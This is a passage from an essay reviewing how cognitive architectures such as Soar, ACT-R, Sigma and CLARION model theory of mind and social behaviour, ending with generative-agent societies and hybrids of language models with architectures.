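This lets the pilot infer things it cannot see, such as a missile its radar cannot detect. First the opponent turns to point straight at the pilot, which fits the operator for firing a missile. The pilot notes a possible missile but marks it as unlikely. Then the opponent turns 35 degrees away, which pilots typically do after firing so that they can keep guiding the missile while closing more slowly. The pilot now marks the missile as likely and turns at right angles to the opponent. The opponent's radar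 loses track of the pilot, and the missile loses its guidance.

The same turn could have been the start of a retreat. The pilot has no time to explore every explanation, so it commits to one, choosing the most dangerous in urgent cases. If the opponent keeps turning until it faces home, the prediction fails. The pilot then replaces the operators it attributed to the opponent, starting with the most detailed and working upwards, until one fits the present situation. It does not reconsider earlier moments.

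In simulated fights, failed predictions involved at most 17% of the tracking operators, and the pilot recovered in time to respond. Against four opponents, it could not track everyone and was shot down. These tests measured whether the pilot survived and recognised manoeuvres, but did not compare its inferences with those of human pilots.

### ACT-R: learning to answer false-belief questions

Psychologists disagree about how people understand each other. According to *theory-theory*, children learn general laws about how beliefs and desires lead to actions, and apply them to others. According to *simulation theory*, people imagine being in the other person's position and use their own decision-making to see what they would do. The Soar agents are clear examples of simulation. Some accounts, such as *A Bayesian Framework for False Belief Reasoning in Children*, combine the two.

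Hiatt and Trafton's ACT-R model also combines them. It processes a well-known scene in which Sally puts a marble in her box and leaves, and Anne moves it to her own box. The model records each event and who saw it. When asked where Sally believes the marble is, the model at first uses a beginner's rule that recalls the most active location, Anne's box, and it receives a punishment. A competing rule checks whether Sally knew about the move. If she did not, the model looks for a location she did see. This brings a reward, so the checking rule gains utility and gradually takes over.

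Hiatt and Trafton thought that children's brains also have to mature. They added a number to ACT-R that sets the chance that a child can carry out the check at all, and raised it from 0.5 at about age two to 0.8 at 44 months and 0.95 at 68 months. They compared the model with Wellman, Cross and Watson's 2001 analysis of many experiments. In that analysis, more than 80% of answers were wrong at 30 months, half were right at 44 months, and the odds of a correct answer nearly tripled with each year.

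The model's answers followed a similar curve. Age explained 51% of the variation in them, against 39% for the children, and Hiatt and Trafton took this as support for the model. But the two percentages measure how closely each set of answers follows age, not how closely the model's answers match the children's. Hiatt and Trafton had also seen the children's results before they decided how much practice corresponds to a year of life.

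A harder task involves desires as well as beliefs. Sally wants to put a piece of fish under the empty box, but while she is away a kitten crawls from one box to the other. She thinks the kitten is still under the first box, so she will choose the box where it now is. Only 25% of 16 children answered correctly. Their average age was four and three-quarters, and all of them had passed an ordinary false-belief task. When the question was where Sally would *first* try to put the fish, 71% answered correctly.

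For this task, the model works out Sally's belief and passes it to a copy of itself, which decides where to put the fish. Hiatt and Trafton gave each simulation a size. The probability that a simulation succeeds is the child's simulation ability divided by its size, up to a maximum of 1. For a child with an ability of 1, the copy always runs for the easier question, which has a size of 1, and runs a third of the time for the harder question, which has a size of 3. The model matched the children, but Hiatt and Trafton acknowledge that the choice of 3 was ad hoc.

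### Two models of the same mistake

Arslan and colleagues wanted the change from wrong to right answers to come from ACT-R itself, without extra numbers for maturation. Hiatt and Trafton (2014), in *Modeling the Development of Theory of Mind*, contrast this with their own approach, which concentrates on the development of abilities such as simulation. Arslan and colleagues built two models of the second-order chocolate question. Both reason in the same way:

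1. Recall the latest fact about the chocolate, which is that the mother put it on the TV stand. A zero-order strategy answers "TV stand".
2. Check whether Murat saw this. He did not, so recall the last move he saw, which was Ayla's. A first-order strategy answers "toy box".
3. Check whether Ayla saw Murat watching. She did not, so recall where Murat himself had put the chocolate. A second-order strategy answers "drawer".

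The models differ in how they learn which strategy to use. In the *reinforcement* model, each strategy is a rule with a utility, which starts at 100 for zero-order, 25 for first-order and 5 for second-order. Each wrong answer cuts the utility of the rule that produced it by about a fifth, so after six wrong answers the zero-order rule has fallen to 26, about level with the first-order rule. The model then switches between the two at random until both have dropped far enough for the second-order rule to be chosen.

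In the *instance-based* model, the strategies are chunks in declarative memory. The model starts with a very active zero-order chunk. When it gets feedback that its answer was wrong, and nothing more, it stores a chunk for the strategy one level higher. Each further mistake strengthens this chunk, until the model retrieves it instead of the old one. The model then makes first-order mistakes, which strengthen the second-order chunk. First-order answers become more common than zero-order ones after about ten attempts, and second-order answers become as common as first-order ones after about 26. By the fiftieth attempt, the model always answers correctly.

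The instance-based model therefore predicts that children who understand first-order beliefs but fail the second-order question will mostly say "toy box", while the reinforcement model predicts no such preference. Arslan and colleagues stated this difference before analysing answers from 72 Dutch children aged five and six. They had excluded seven others who got both second-order questions right, because they were interested in the mistakes.

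The remaining children answered correctly 17% of the time. Of their wrong answers, 65% were first-order, 29% were zero-order and 6% were "I don't know". This supports the instance-based model, and it is better evidence than a fit made after the data were collected. However, the model predicts almost no zero-order answers from children at this stage, far fewer than they gave.

The order of the questions may also have encouraged first-order answers. The experimenter asked the first-order question just before the second-order one, and under ACT-R's theory of memory, a strategy that a child has just used should be easier to retrieve. In preliminary results from low-income preschools, 60% of the answers were zero-order and only about 20% first-order, which Arslan and colleagues take as a sign that this order does not produce first-order answers by itself. But those results also contradict the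 instance-based model's prediction. Arslan and colleagues suggest that the children's backgrounds explain the difference, because their own participants came from mostly upper-middle-class families and attended a high-achieving school.

Both models predict that children can improve even if they are told only that an answer was wrong. The instance-based model also predicts that explanations will help, because it revises its strategy deliberately. Preliminary results from a training study by the same group agree with both predictions.

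### Sigma: a graph that contains both players

Sigma can represent another person's choice as one more variable in its graph. The *prisoner's dilemma* shows how this works. Two players each decide whether to cooperate or defect, without knowing what the other will do:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | 3 each | You get 1, other gets 4 |
| You defect | You get 4, other gets 1 | 2 each |

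Suppose you start by treating the other player's choices as equally likely. A factor node multiplies these probabilities by your payoffs and adds up the results, so cooperating is worth 2 and defecting is worth 3. The other player has the same payoffs, so if they choose in proportion to these values, they will cooperate 40% of the time. Sending these new probabilities back through your payoffs gives 1.8 for cooperating and 2.8 for defecting. Each pass adds another layer of "I think that you think", and defecting always has the higher value.

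Pynadath, Rosenbloom and colleagues built Sigma agents for classic two-player games in *Modeling Two-Player Games in the Sigma Graphical Cognitive Architecture* (2013). Their approach follows PsychSim, an earlier system for simulating social interaction, according to the USC Institute for Creative Technologies' *Cognitive Architecture* page. In these games, each player knows what the other wants. In 2014, Pynadath, Rosenbloom and Stacy Marsella dropped this assumption, and their agents used reinforcement learning to work out which of several possible reward functions the other player had.

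Ustun and colleagues use the same method in their shoplifting scene. A thief grabs an item and runs either to the door they came in by or to the door nearest the item, and a guard must reach the right door first. The guard first learns two sets of values for the thief's moves, one for each possible goal. When the thief starts to run, the guard looks up the value of each step under each goal. If the thief steps left, and that step is worth 8 to a thief heading for the entrance and 2 to a thief heading for the nearest door, the guard gives the entrance a probability of 80%.

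The guard identified the correct door very quickly, without having to work out the thief's whole route. But both characters were programs, and Ustun and colleagues did not test whether a human guard would reach the same conclusion at the same moment, or whether real thieves choose doors this way. The guard also considered only the two goals that the modellers gave it.

### Cooperation and trust between people

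ACT-R's models of games are backed by more human data, although the earliest contains no theory of mind. In 2000 Christian Lebiere, Dieter Wallach and Robert West modelled people playing the prisoner's dilemma for many rounds with the same partner. Before each move, the model recalls the result of cooperating and the result of defecting that are most active in its memory, then picks the option with the better result.

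With the payoffs above, a pair that has mostly defected will remember getting 2 for defecting and 1 for cooperating, so both keep defecting. Occasionally noise leads both to cooperate in the same round. If the resulting 3 becomes their most active memory of cooperating, it is higher than the 2 they remember for defecting, and cooperation can continue until one of them recalls getting 4 for defecting while the other cooperated. The model reproduced the main trends in published data from human pairs. Its players choose moves using only remembered payoffs, which suggests that people could learn to cooperate without thinking about each other's beliefs.

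That account leaves out what carries over from one game to another. Ion Juvina, Lebiere, Cleotilde Gonzalez and others had pairs of people play the prisoner's dilemma and Chicken, a game in which both players do worst if both are aggressive, in either order. Experience with a partner in the first game changed how people behaved in the second. The researchers' 2015 model predicts the partner's next move from memory. It also keeps a level of trust, which rises or falls with the partner's behaviour and changes what the model counts as a reward. The same model accounted for the human data in both games, but the trust mechanism is the researchers' addition and not a standard part of ACT-R, so the fit supports their theory of trust more than it supports the architecture.

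### Inferring what someone wants by watching

Nguyen and Gonzalez (2021), in *Theory of Mind From Observation in Cognitive Models and Humans*, tested whether instance-based learning could also explain how people infer a goal. Their observer watches an agent move around an 11-by-11 grid with obstacles and four coloured objects. The agent has learned to prefer one colour, but the observer sees only its movements. The observer then predicts the agent's first step and final object in a new grid. Nguyen and Gonzalez kept the usual noise of 0.25 and decay of 0.5, and did not fit the model to any data.

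The model predicted the right object 60% of the time in simple grids and 35% in complex ones, where a less valuable object was much closer to the agent. Guessing would be right 25% of the time. The 198 people who did the task were also more accurate in simple grids, and their accuracy did not differ significantly from the model's at any level of difficulty.

This is a good result for a model with no fitted parameters, but it is weaker evidence than a close match would be. The model's averages had margins of error of about nine percentage points, so the comparison could have missed a moderate difference between the model and people. The model learned from 500 episodes and people from 20, although people could see the whole grid. People's accuracy did not correlate significantly with their scores on questionnaires about false beliefs, recursive thinking and perspective-taking, so the task may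 draw on other skills.

A second experiment adapted the Sally–Anne test. The agent had to visit a star before going to its favourite object, and in the meantime the objects sometimes swapped places. The agent saw the swap only if it happened nearby, and otherwise went back to the old location. The observer learned to predict both cases, but Nguyen and Gonzalez trained it on how often agents went back after swaps at different distances. It could have made the same predictions by linking distance to behaviour, without representing what the agent believed. Nguyen and Gonzalez did not compare the results of this experiment with people's.

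### When the other person is different

Many of these models assume that other people reason "like me", which Arslan and colleagues write into their model as a piece of general knowledge. Under this assumption, an agent that can act already has most of what it needs to predict others.

The first difficulty is working out what the other person knows. Laird's Quake agent uses its own map to predict the enemy's moves, so it will expect a newcomer to go and collect an item the newcomer doesn't know about. The false-belief models avoid this mistake by recording who saw each event. That is manageable in a story with five relevant facts, but an observer has not seen most of the events that a real person's knowledge comes from.

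Differences in values cause similar problems. An enemy who prefers a different weapon will go to a different room, so Laird extended the Quake agent to record each opponent's preferences. An opponent's expectations also change, since a player who has walked into one ambush will expect another. Tambe and Rosenbloom point out that their method does not require the opponent to use the same manoeuvres as the agent, but it does require an accurate model of the ones the opponent uses. Their simulated pilot lost track of what an opponent was doing when its assumptions about the opponent's missiles were badly wrong.

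In 2016, Stevens, Taatgen and Cnossen used simulations to compare two ways of predicting a partner's moves in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. One instance-based agent took the opponent's perspective and used its own way of choosing to work out what the opponent would do. Another learned which moves the opponent tended to make after particular earlier moves. This second agent earned more than an agent that made no predictions and was better at encouraging cooperation. The perspective-taking agent gained neither advantage because it lacked important information about its opponent. All the players were programs, so the results show which method works better in that game, not which one people use.

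An observer that learns from past behaviour can also misjudge what other agents have seen. When the agents could see the swap, Nguyen and Gonzalez's observer predicted the behaviour of other instance-based agents better than that of reinforcement learners, partly because the instance-based agents responded to the swap more consistently. Its predictions were badly wrong for agents that moved at random. These agents seldom returned to the old location, so the observer treated them as if they had seen a swap that was out of their view.

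People may share some of these weaknesses. Three-year-olds usually say that Murat will look where the chocolate really is, as if he knew what they know. A stricter test for adults could teach two groups of players to prefer different weapons, then ask both groups to predict the moves of a stranger whose preferences they do not know. If people understand others by simulating themselves, each group's mistakes should lean towards its own favourite weapon, whereas if they rely on general laws about what players want, both groups should make similar mistakes.

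## Where do they fall short as models of social behaviour?

Predicting one opponent's next move is a small part of social life. People also take offence, keep promises, follow unwritten rules and belong to groups that outlast them. In his last years, Newell asked what an agent would need to do all this. He and Kathleen Carley, a sociologist at Carnegie Mellon, gave their answer in *The Nature of the Social Agent*, published in 1994, two years after his death.

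### Carley and Newell's grid

Carley and Newell used a grid that orders agents by the limits on their thinking and situations by the social knowledge they require. An omnipotent agent knows everything relevant, a rational one reasons perfectly from what it knows, and a boundedly rational one also has limited time and attention. A cognitive agent has the particular memories and learning processes of a human mind, and the last kind also has emotions. The situations range from a solitary task, through other agents, real-time interaction, social structure (such as ranks and roles) and social goals, to culture and history.

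"The Nature of the Social Agent" (Carley and Newell, 1994) argues that limits help to make agents social. An omnipotent agent never needs to ask for advice or trust a colleague, but people have to rely on one another because their knowledge and memory are limited. By this argument, Soar's unlimited working memory makes it a worse model of social behaviour as well as of human memory.

Soar is a cognitive agent because it has human-like mechanisms for processing information but no emotions. The range of social situations it can handle depends on what a modeller teaches it, and in the early 1990s that was little more than simple tasks with other agents present.

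Carley went on to compare groups of Soar agents with groups of people. Carley, Prietula and Lin (1998), in *Design Versus Cognition*, used a simplified radar task. Nine analysts each saw three of an aircraft's nine characteristics and judged whether it was friendly, neutral or hostile. In a team, the majority decided. In a hierarchy, a manager who saw only the analysts' opinions decided. The researchers also varied whether trios of analysts saw the same three facts or every analyst saw a different set. The percentages show how many of 30 problems each kind of group got right:

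| | Team, same facts | Team, different facts | Hierarchy, same facts | Hierarchy, different facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 50.0 | 56.7 | 46.7 | 55.0 |
| Soar agents | 73.3 | 63.3 | 63.3 | 53.3 |
| Agents that choose whatever was right most often | 88.3 | 85.0 | 45.0 | 50.0 |
| Agents that guess in proportion to past results | 78.3 | 71.7 | 40.0 | 36.7 |
| Agents that follow a fixed rule | 81.7 | 85.0 | 81.7 | 85.0 |

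The Soar agents matched people most closely, with an average error of 12 percentage points compared with 17 to 31 for the simpler agents. But people did better when analysts saw different facts, while the Soar agents did 10 points worse. The human differences amount to only two or three problems out of 30, so they are weak evidence about organisations in general.

The members of the human groups also never met. Each worked alone at a computer, and the researchers combined their answers afterwards. The Soar agents had little to communicate except their opinions, and Carley and colleagues called them "still rudimentary". In the same study, they compared simulations with 69 real organisations in crises such as the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill, but used only the simpler agents. They concluded that simple agents may be good enough for modelling large organisations, but that small groups need more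 realistic ones.

### Emotions and motives

Soar lacked emotion on Carley and Newell's grid. Marinier, Laird and Lewis (2009) tried to add it in *A computational unification of cognitive behavior and emotion*. They began with Newell's sequence for quick responses, which runs from perceiving a signal to moving. The sequence includes a step for attending to something but does not specify what makes one thing more worth attending to than another. *Appraisal theories* of emotion fill this gap. They hold that emotions come from judging a situation on dimensions such as its relevance to one's goals, how unexpected it is and who caused it.

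Suppose a person has to press a button to turn off a light, and the experimenter secretly disables the button. The model works through the situation as follows:

1. When the person decides to press, they predict that the light will go off, with high confidence.
2. The light stays on. Comparing the result with the prediction produces a large discrepancy, and a large discrepancy after a confident prediction amounts to surprise.
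3. The person tries again with less confidence, so the next failure is less surprising.
4. The emotion that follows depends on whom the person blames. Someone who thinks they broke the button may feel shame, and someone who suspects the experimenter may feel anger.

Soar already needs most of these judgements to decide what to do, so modelling emotion takes little extra work. Marinier and colleagues judged the model by whether its behaviour was qualitatively consistent with the two theories they had combined. This shows that the theories can work together in one program, but not that people's feelings follow the same course. The shame and the anger also depend on a judgement about another person's intentions, which makes emotion and theory of mind hard to model separately.

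Ustun and colleagues point out that most emotion models for Soar and ACT-R sat outside the core architecture. Sigma's developers avoided this by building measures of surprise and progress into its graph, where they can direct attention. *Group cohesion in multi-agent scenarios as an emergent behavior* (2022) criticises mainstream architectures more broadly for treating emotion as one more module to fill in later, and builds its agents around needs instead.

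The architects have accepted part of this criticism. Juvina, West and colleagues (2018) wrote in *Emotion in the Common Model of Cognition* that emotions belong in the model, but that their paper did not represent a consensus even within their own working group. A more specific 2024 proposal by Rosenbloom and colleagues links its modules for emotion and self-assessment to each other and to every existing part of the model. These connections make sense if emotion affects everything from perception to memory, but they make the proposal hard to test, because almost any effect of mood on behaviour would be compatible with it.

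None of these designs fully explains where a person's goals come from. In Soar and ACT-R, the modeller usually supplies the goal and decides what counts as a reward. For example, an ACT-R model will seek approval only if someone has written a rule that rewards approval.

### Norms and conversation

Modellers also supply most of a model's social knowledge. A model that waits its turn or defers to a superior does so because it has a rule for it, which doesn't explain why people have the norm. The architects usually reply that norms are knowledge, which agents can learn. Rosie, an agent built in Soar, learns new tasks from a person's instructions, for example.

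Fisher and Curley, in *Integrating social sampling theory into ACT-R*, go beyond writing norms by hand. They note that researchers have put much less effort into applying architectures to social phenomena than to individual cognition. Social sampling theory proposes that people judge what is normal by recalling examples from the people they know, and adjust the opinions they express to avoid standing out. ACT-R already models which examples come to mind. At its usual decay rate, a memory of a colleague leaving early gets about five times as much activation from a sighting an hour ago as from one 24 hours ago. A model that combines the two theories could explain why people misjudge a norm, as well as how they learn it.

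Conversation has been harder to model. In the Mission Rehearsal Exercise, an early-2000s training system for junior leaders in the US Army, a Soar-based system ran in a virtual-reality scene. Later characters built in a similar way negotiated with trainees from other cultures. Ustun and colleagues write that such characters needed external modules to perceive and communicate acceptably. Sigma's developers moved speech recognition into the graph, but recognising words is a small part of conversation. People also have to notice hints and remember what they have already agreed.

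### Long relationships and large populations

Most of the games in the models described earlier involve two players and last less than an hour. Real relationships last for years, and people in groups form alliances, gossip and punish one another on a third person's behalf. Existing mechanisms could model some of this. Soar's episodic memory could store years of dealings with a friend, and ACT-R's trust mechanism could keep a separate level of trust for each colleague. But few researchers have collected the data needed to test such models, because following a group for months is much harder than bringing pairs of students into a laboratory.

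Computing requirements are a further obstacle. A person awake for 16 hours goes through more than a million 50 ms cycles a day, so simulating 10,000 people in full for ten years would take about 42 trillion cycles. *Implementing a “Fast and Frugal” Cognitive Model* (2011) describes a simulation of conflict between herders and farmers across a 150 km by 150 km region of east Africa. It reports that researchers normally consider ACT-R, Soar and the architecture CLARION too computationally intensive and too flexible for social simulations. The project used a handful of simple decision rules instead.

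The objection about flexibility is more serious than the one about computing power, since computers get faster. An architecture gives modellers many choices, and they cannot tell from a few regional totals which choices were right. The agents in the African simulation also represented whole families, but no cognitive architecture is a theory of how a family decides.

ACT-R's researchers have responded to the objection that large simulations need too much computation by simplifying their models. David Reitter and Lebiere wrote ACT-UP, a toolkit that keeps ACT-R's memory equations but lets the modeller skip the individual rules. This makes large networks of agents practical to simulate, but it loses the detailed timing predictions that are ACT-R's main strength.

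### Is social knowledge enough?

A dispute about the nature of social ability underlies these shortfalls. Researchers who share Newell's view hold that social thought is general cognition applied to social knowledge. Facts about people go into the same memory as facts about arithmetic, and Soar models an opponent in the same kind of substate that it uses to solve water-jug puzzles. Carley and Newell thought a fully social agent would also need emotions, but they did not propose a separate social part of the mind.

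Ron Sun, who created CLARION, holds that people also have built-in social motives. *Prolegomena to Cognitive Social Sciences* (Sun, 2012) argues that culture works through individual minds and can suppress some motives and encourage others, but has to accord with human motivation as a whole. Looking only at learning, memory and skills is therefore not enough. One of Sun's examples is the finding that people remember slightly strange ideas, such as a talking tree, better than ordinary or very strange ones, which may help religions to spread. Explaining this requires only a theory of memory. Another example, that religion answers a need for safety, does require a motive, but Sun acknowledges that some researchers dispute it.

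CLARION has separate subsystems for action, for facts and reasoning, for motivation, and for regulating the others. It represents motives as *drives*. *Motivational Representations within a Computational Cognitive Architecture* divides the innate drives into low-level ones, such as hunger, and high-level ones, which mostly concern social needs. Sun includes belonging, recognition, power and fairness among the high-level drives. *Can A Cognitive Architecture Fundamentally Enhance LLMs?* (2024) explains that the regulating subsystem chooses a goal based on the active drives, and the agent then chooses actions to suit that goal.

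In simplified form, a drive's strength is how strongly the situation encourages it multiplied by how far the need is unmet. Suppose an office worker walks into a canteen and sees some colleagues at a distant table, which encourages joining them at a strength of 0.8. If the worker has eaten alone all week, the unmet need for company might be 0.9, so the drive has a strength of 0.72. If the hunger drive is 0.30, the worker crosses the room before eating. After a week of shared lunches, the unmet need might be 0.2 and the drive 0.16, which is weaker than hunger, so the worker takes the nearest seat.

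CLARION's social simulations don't yet settle the dispute. Sun and Naveh (2004) gave CLARION agents the radar task that Carley's groups had done. They reproduced the human pattern better than Soar's agents had, with teams outperforming hierarchies and analysts who saw different facts outperforming those who saw the same ones. However, the human scores were already public, and the pattern depended on how long the agents trained. *A cognitively based simulation of academic science* uses CLARION agents in place of an earlier equation-based model of how science grows, and reports results comparable to that model's and to human data. If both models match the human data, the match is no evidence that the cognitive detail matters.

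A third simulation put agents in tribes that had to find food in harsh, medium or benign conditions. Agents in some tribes kept their own food, while those in others contributed to a central store. The agents' cognitive settings were related to which arrangement suited their tribe, so Sun suggests that no institution is best for every kind of mind. His evidence is a comparison of simulated tribes with each other. All three simulations predate the work that added motives, so they test CLARION's account of learning but not its account of social drives.

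Some evidence from neuroscience favours Sun. In 2020 Livia Tomova, Rebecca Saxe and colleagues kept 40 people alone for ten hours, and on another day had them fast for ten hours. After isolation, the midbrain responded to pictures of people socialising much as it responded to pictures of food after fasting. This fits CLARION's drives, which describe needs that grow when they go unmet. The result does not show that the need for company is innate, since people could have learned over many years to find company rewarding.

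Cultural differences do less to settle the disagreement between Newell's side and Sun's. Joseph Henrich and colleagues had people in 15 small societies play a game in which one player offers a share of some money and the other can refuse, leaving both with nothing. Average offers ranged from about a quarter of the money to more than half. Newell's side can attribute this variation to local knowledge, and Sun's can attribute it to a shared motive that each culture shapes.

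A choice experiment would separate the two more clearly. One group of participants would spend a day alone and another a day in company. Both would then choose repeatedly between a well-paid task alone and a worse-paid one with a partner. Sun's theory predicts that the isolated group will give up more money for a partner. A Soar model without a social drive predicts no difference, because participants learn nothing about the tasks from a day alone. An instance-based model in ACT-R might even predict the opposite, since pleasant memories of company would be fresher in the group that had just spent a day with others. Each side would have to state its prediction before the experiment, because afterwards a modeller could add a reward for company to any of the three architectures.

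### Testing models against whole groups

In 2018 Mark Orr, Lebiere, Stocco and others proposed in *Multi-Scale Resolution of Cognitive Architectures* that models of individuals and models of societies should constrain each other. A researcher would first fit a cognitive model to individuals, then let many copies interact and compare the outcome with data from a real group. If the two didn't match, the researcher would revisit the individual model, even if it had fitted the laboratory data well.

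The procedure works best where a theory of individuals makes a distinctive prediction about groups. Instance-based learning does this because people who learn alone neglect rare events partly because they may never encounter them. If ten people each try a risky option five times and share all their results, the chance that none of them has seen an outcome that occurs 10% of the time is 0.5%, compared with 59% for one person trying it five times alone. Groups that talk should therefore neglect rare events much less than people who learn alone, unless they trust other people's reports less than their own experience. Researchers could measure both the neglect of rare events and the trust in others' reports.

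In other cases, very different individual models produce the same group outcome, as the radar study's conclusion about large organisations suggests, so a good match is little evidence of how the mind works. Researchers also have few attempts to learn from. In one from 2021, Peter Pirolli, Carley, Lebiere, Orr and others used social-media data to drive ACT-R-based agents in a model of regional mask-wearing during the Covid-19 pandemic.

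### Societies of language-model agents

Language models supply much of what the architectures lack, because the text they learn from is full of norms, roles and small talk. In 2023 Joon Sung Park and colleagues at Stanford and Google published *Generative Agents*, which put 25 characters in a simulated village. Each character had a paragraph of biography and ran on OpenAI's GPT-3.5. A program around the language model kept a written record of everything the character saw and did. To decide what to do next, it retrieved the records with the highest total of three scores:

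- *Recency*, which falls by 0.5% for each hour since the character last retrieved the record. It is 89% of its starting value after a day and 43% after a week.
- *Importance*, a rating from 1 to 10 that the language model gives. Breakfast scores low and a break-up scores high.
- *Relevance*, or how close the record's meaning is to the present situation.

The sum resembles ACT-R's activation, but its recency score decays exponentially, unlike human memory, and the researchers chose the decay rate because it was useful. Two or three times a day, each character also drew general conclusions from its recent records and stored them.

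The researchers gave one character the idea of holding a Valentine's Day party. Within two days, 13 of the 25 characters had heard about it. Twelve received invitations and five came, though nobody had written a rule for inviting people or spreading news. But the characters still broke obvious social norms. Some entered shops after closing time, and some walked into an occupied bathroom meant for one person. They were also too polite and agreed to suggestions too easily.

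In the main evaluation, 100 people ranked characters' interview answers by how believable they were. The full system's answers ranked above those from versions without some of its memory functions, and above those crowd workers had written in character. Believability is a useful standard for a game, but it depends on what observers expect people to do, and the study did not compare the simulated village with a real one.

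For *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024), Park's group interviewed 1,052 Americans for two hours each and gave each transcript to a language model, which then answered questions as that person. On a standard social survey, the agents matched people's answers 69% of the time. People matched their own answers 81% of the time when asked again two weeks later, so the agents were 85% as accurate as the people themselves. The equivalent figure was 0.80 on personality tests and 0.66 on games about sharing and trusting. The agents were therefore weakest on the part of the test closest to social behaviour, and they answered separately, without interacting.

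Later evaluations have been mixed. In 2025, Tianyi Peng, Olivier Toubia and colleagues ran 19 studies with people and their "digital twins", built from each person's answers to hundreds of survey questions. The twins were about 75% accurate, no better than agents given only a person's demographics, and their answers correlated with the person's real answers at only about 0.2. The two projects used different information and different questions, so a long interview may well work better than a survey. Maik Larooij and Petter Törnberg, also in 2025, reviewed simulations of this kind and found that many relied on subjective judgements of believability.

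Interacting agents can also develop norms. Ariel Flint Ashery, Luca Maria Aiello and Andrea Baronchelli (2025) had language-model agents meet in random pairs and try to pick the same name for something. Each agent remembered only its last few meetings, yet whole populations settled on one name, and a small committed minority could overturn it. In 2026 researchers had agents with different moral dispositions try to survive as hunter-gatherers, much as Sun's tribes had, and found that cooperation and mutual help were the main drivers of survival. Neither these agents nor Sun's tribes have real counterparts to check them against.

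The agent societies can reproduce social behaviour without explaining it, and better scores would not fix this. A language model trained on thousands of accounts of parties can simulate a party without any theory of why people hold them. If simulated voters polarise, the cause might be the way they interact or the many articles about polarisation in the training data. Researchers can vary the agents' memory or the network connecting them and see what changes, but the language model, which does most of the social reasoning, remains opaque to them. Like Centaur, the model also has no theory of timing or forgetting.

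*From Cognitive Architectures to Language Agents* (Fan and Lan, 2026) compares ten older architectures with 42 recent systems and finds that language agents have acquired many of the same functions, often independently. It also identifies gaps, including the lack of ACT-R's link between activation and response time and Soar's step from impasse to learned rule. These mechanisms let the older systems predict response times and the effects of practice.

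### Joining a language model to an architecture

Hybrid systems try to combine the knowledge in language models with the mechanisms of cognitive architectures. In 2023 Konstantinos Mitsopoulos, Pirolli, Lebiere and colleagues proposed *psychologically valid generative agents* for simulating populations. A cognitive architecture makes each agent's decisions, a language model produces what the agent says, and a program that detects opinions in real text sets the agent's starting views. Agents would then change their views according to a stated theory of memory and choice.

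Soar's developers have used language models mainly as a source of knowledge. In a 2024 system by James Kirk, Robert Wray and Laird, a simulated robot tidying a kitchen queries a language model about what to do with each object. It collects several answers, uses Soar to reject those that do not fit its abilities or surroundings, and repairs others. The robot completed 77% to 94% of the tasks without help, and all of them when a person could approve or reject its suggestions. Where a household keeps its mugs is a small social convention, so the same method might supply norms that modellers now write by hand.

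LLM-ACTR, which Siyu Wu, Ritter and colleagues presented in 2024, trains a language model on the internal decisions of an ACT-R model, so that the language model's choices in a manufacturing problem become more like ACT-R's. This may improve the choices, but it puts the theory inside a network where nobody can read it. In a 2024 paper on CLARION and language models, Sun favours keeping the two separate, with the language model acting as intuition and the architecture adding explicit rules and motives.

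Hybrids that combine a cognitive architecture with a language model improve an agent's social knowledge, but a language model that describes loneliness well does not give the agent a need for company. They also make it harder to tell which part produces a good match with human behaviour. Researchers could find out by changing one part at a time. If a simulated town behaves the same with a different language model but changes when ACT-R's forgetting is switched off, the theory of memory explains some of the behaviour. If the reverse is true, the architecture contributes little.
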